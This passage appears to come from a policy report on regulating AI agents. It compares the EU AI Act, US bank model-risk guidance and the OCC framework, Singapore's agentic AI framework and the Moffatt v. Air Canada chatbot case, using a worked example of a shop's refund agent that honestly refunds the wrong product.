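Article 14 also requires systems to be designed to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. But a reviewer who is aware of it can still approve an incorrect refund, and the article sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

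Deployers will have to show that their oversight exists in practice. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that an organisational chart is not enough to prove this. A company needs a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for intervening, an escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This evidence would show that somebody could have stopped a wrong action, but not that they were likely to recognise one, particularly if the trigger is abnormal behaviour, because a plausible mistake looks normal.

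The logging duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, according to the wording of Article 26 reproduced by activeMind.legal. A company that rents its agent may hold the payment records while the vendor holds the messages and tool calls, so the contract should specify who keeps the logs and how quickly the company can get them. Under the same article, a financial institution is deemed to meet its duty to monitor if it complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law, so a bank can satisfy the duty with evidence of a process.

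Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but accuracy is a property of the system as a whole. A hiring tool could be as accurate as its provider declared and still reject a particular applicant by mistake.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force six days earlier. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A grace period exempts most systems already in use before those dates until their design changes significantly. Vendors often replace the model inside an agent, so how long an agent stays exempt will often depend on whether a new model counts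 as a significant change.

### Outcomes analysis in US banks

Bank supervisors have long asked for something closer to a check on results. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7. It covered methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default.

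The guidance's main principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the knowledge to find a model's faults and the influence to get them corrected. It favoured separating these people from the model's developers. It also warned against relying on the model's users, who are less likely to question a result that benefits them. The OCC (2011) summarised validation as having three parts:

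- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the model's theory, assumptions and data suit its purpose.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.
- **Outcomes analysis:** whether its estimates match what happened.

Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, and 300 do so instead of the expected 200. If defaults were independent of one another, the standard deviation would be

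√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

so a difference of 100 would be far too large to put down to chance. Defaults tend to rise together in a recession, which the bank would have to take into account, but it has good reason to re-examine the model. The comparison works because the borrowers' payments provide an answer that the model did not write.

Outcomes analysis suits agents whose decisions can later be checked against actual results, such as one that estimates how many kettles the shop will sell next month. A refund agent's decisions can seldom be checked this way, because the payment records show only what the agent decided. Someone would have to read the customer's message and decide which refund was right.

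### What replaced the 2011 guidance

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It keeps effective challenge, validation, monitoring and outcomes analysis, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it, but they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices.

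A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes deterministic, rule-based software that has no statistical or financial theory behind it. If a bank used a rule engine as a guardrail for a refund agent, both the agent and the guardrail would be out of scope.

The exclusion probably changes less than it seems to. An agent that decides which payment to reverse doesn't produce a quantitative estimate, so much of its work would have fallen outside the 2011 definition too, though the 2011 guidance called for a rigorous control process for more qualitative methods. Under the 2026 version, banks should use their own risk management to choose controls for whatever it doesn't cover. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, criticizes this for leaving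 bankers to work out the rules for agents themselves.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it previously called AI. The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication. The OCC says, for example, that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

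The framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises them as approval before an action takes effect ("human in the loop") and active monitoring with a practical ability to intervene ("human on the loop"). Under the second, a refund is final before anyone looks at it unless the bank delays the payment. The framework suggests that banks monitor rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance, and test how they would detect, contain and repair failures of their more consequential systems.

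All of this is advice to examiners. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the document sets no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks will probably read it closely anyway, since it shows what an examiner may ask. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have something similar. Their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

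More federal guidance may follow. In April the OCC (2026) said the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request imposes no rules, as The Daily Record (2026) points out, but it helps agencies decide whether to write them. Meanwhile, a bank's existing legal obligations apply whether an employee or an agent handles the transaction.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

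Singapore's framework covers a much wider range of agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority developed it, and the Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced it on 22 January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The authority issued an updated version on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

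Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework addresses every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including those that use another company's agent. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four dimensions, which a shop in Singapore might apply like this:

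| Dimension | Possible measure in the shop | Effect on the grinder refund |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and limit risks in advance | The agent may refund only delivered orders, up to $100 | None, because the refund is within the limits |
| Make people meaningfully accountable | The head of customer support answers for refunds | Somebody must deal with the error once it comes to light |
| Use technical controls and processes | Test the agent on customers with several orders | May reveal the weakness before launch |
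| Enable users to act responsibly | Teach staff to compare the product with the customer's message | May catch the error if staff see the case |

Singapore's rules are the only ones of the three that would cover the shop's agent today, and the shop is not legally required to follow them.

### A complete log of the wrong refund

If all these rules applied to the shop, and its log of the grinder refund were complete and accurate, an inspector could look for four kinds of evidence.

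| Evidence | Where the rules seek it | What the inspector finds |
|---|---|---|
| A log exists | AI Act, Articles 12 and 26 | A complete record of the refund |
| A person can intervene | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26; OCC framework | A trained supervisor with the power to stop the agent |
| The company followed a process | US bank guidance; Singapore's framework | A named owner, a risk assessment and test results |
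| The outcome was right | Outcomes analysis in the US bank guidance | Nothing wrong, unless someone compares the refund with the message |

The shop could honestly pass the first three tests. A duty to keep the log preserves evidence of the mistake but doesn't require anyone to compare the refund with the customer's message.

A supervisor could test outcomes on a random sample of refunds, much as accountants sample ledger entries. A reviewer would decide each case from the customer's message, the order history and the policy. The supervisor would hide the agent's decision so that it couldn't influence the reviewer, then compare the two decisions. Drawing the sample from the payment records would also expose refunds missing from the agent's log. Such testing would cost far more than confirming that a log exists, which may be one reason rules tend to require documents.

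### Air Canada's chatbot

Liability gives a person harmed by an agent's error a reason to compare what the agent said with the company's actual policy. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week of buying the first, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

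In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this would make the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It added that customers do not have to check one part of the site against another.

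The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made a misleading statement, and that reasonable reliance on the statement had caused a loss. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and an Air Canada employee had admitted by email that the chatbot used "misleading words". The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and no copy of the contract terms it relied on. It also offered no evidence of the bereavement fare, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight. The tribunal explained that an adjudicator may assume missing evidence would not have helped the party that failed to provide it.

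Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, 15 months after first applying. The tribunal's calculation appears to contain two mistakes. It listed tickets of $794.98 and $845.38, which add up to $1,640.36, but used a total of $1,630.36. It also added $380, $62.12 and $22.11 and got $474.23 instead of $464.23. Both errors reduced the award, which should have been $670.88 by the tribunal's own method. A program that recalculated the totals would have flagged both.

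Business Law Today notes that this is not a court decision, so it carries limited weight elsewhere. It also concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, not an agent that moved money. Its reasoning should still extend to agents fairly easily, because a company that is responsible for what its software tells customers can hardly deny responsibility for a payment the software makes on its behalf.

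### Who discovers the error and who can prove it

Moffatt discovered the error because the airline refused a refund that its chatbot had promised. The customer with the cracked kettle gained $22, so they have no loss to claim. The shop bears the cost, and its contract with the agent's vendor determines whether it can recover anything from them.

If the mistake had gone the other way, and a customer with a broken grinder had been refunded for the kettle, the customer would have lost $22. They could complain, but few people would go to a tribunal over that amount. The fees in Moffatt's case were $125. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to reimburse them, but a customer who lost the case would normally not get them back.

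Liability encourages a company to take care only to the extent that it expects to pay. For one type of error, the expected cost is roughly

number of errors × share that customers notice and pursue × share of those they can prove × loss per error

Suppose the shop makes 200 such mistakes a year. If customers pursue one in ten and can prove three-quarters of those, the shop pays

200 × 0.10 × 0.75 × $22 = $330

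A check that costs $1,000 a year would not pay for itself through avoided claims, even if it prevented every error. If every customer who complained could prove the error, the annual bill for claims would rise only to $440. If customers instead pursued half the errors, it would rise to $1,650, and the check would be worth buying. The shop's customers would notice more mistakes if each refund notice named the product, because someone who has bought both a kettle and a grinder may not know which one "order 1179" refers to.

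These numbers are invented, but they show how logging and liability can support each other. A customer who didn't take a screenshot depends on the company's log for evidence. The log also protects the company against false claims, and the tribunal's treatment of missing evidence gives companies a reason to keep logs even where no law requires them. Keeping logs for six months may not be enough. A company that deleted them after that time would have lost Moffatt's conversation nine months before the decision, unless it had set the record aside when the complaint arrived.

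Oversight duties also help with redress because a named person with authority over the agent has to answer complaints and can correct the instructions that caused them. A customer can't question the agent's vendor about a decision, and an employee can easily blame the software. Air Canada's employee told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. An update could spare later customers the same loss, though it would not undo Moffatt's.

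Insurance can cover some of the cost, but a company shouldn't assume that its existing policies do. According to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, cited by American Banker, US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and standard policies leave significant gaps. The growth figure covers all generative AI lawsuits, so it doesn't show how many involved an agent's honest mistake. An insurer could demand better checks before covering an agent, which would add to the pressure that legal claims put on the company to prevent errors. But a company with full cover and no such conditions has less reason to prevent them. Before relying on a policy, a company should ask whether it covers an action that the agent had permission to take, with no attacker or system failure involved.
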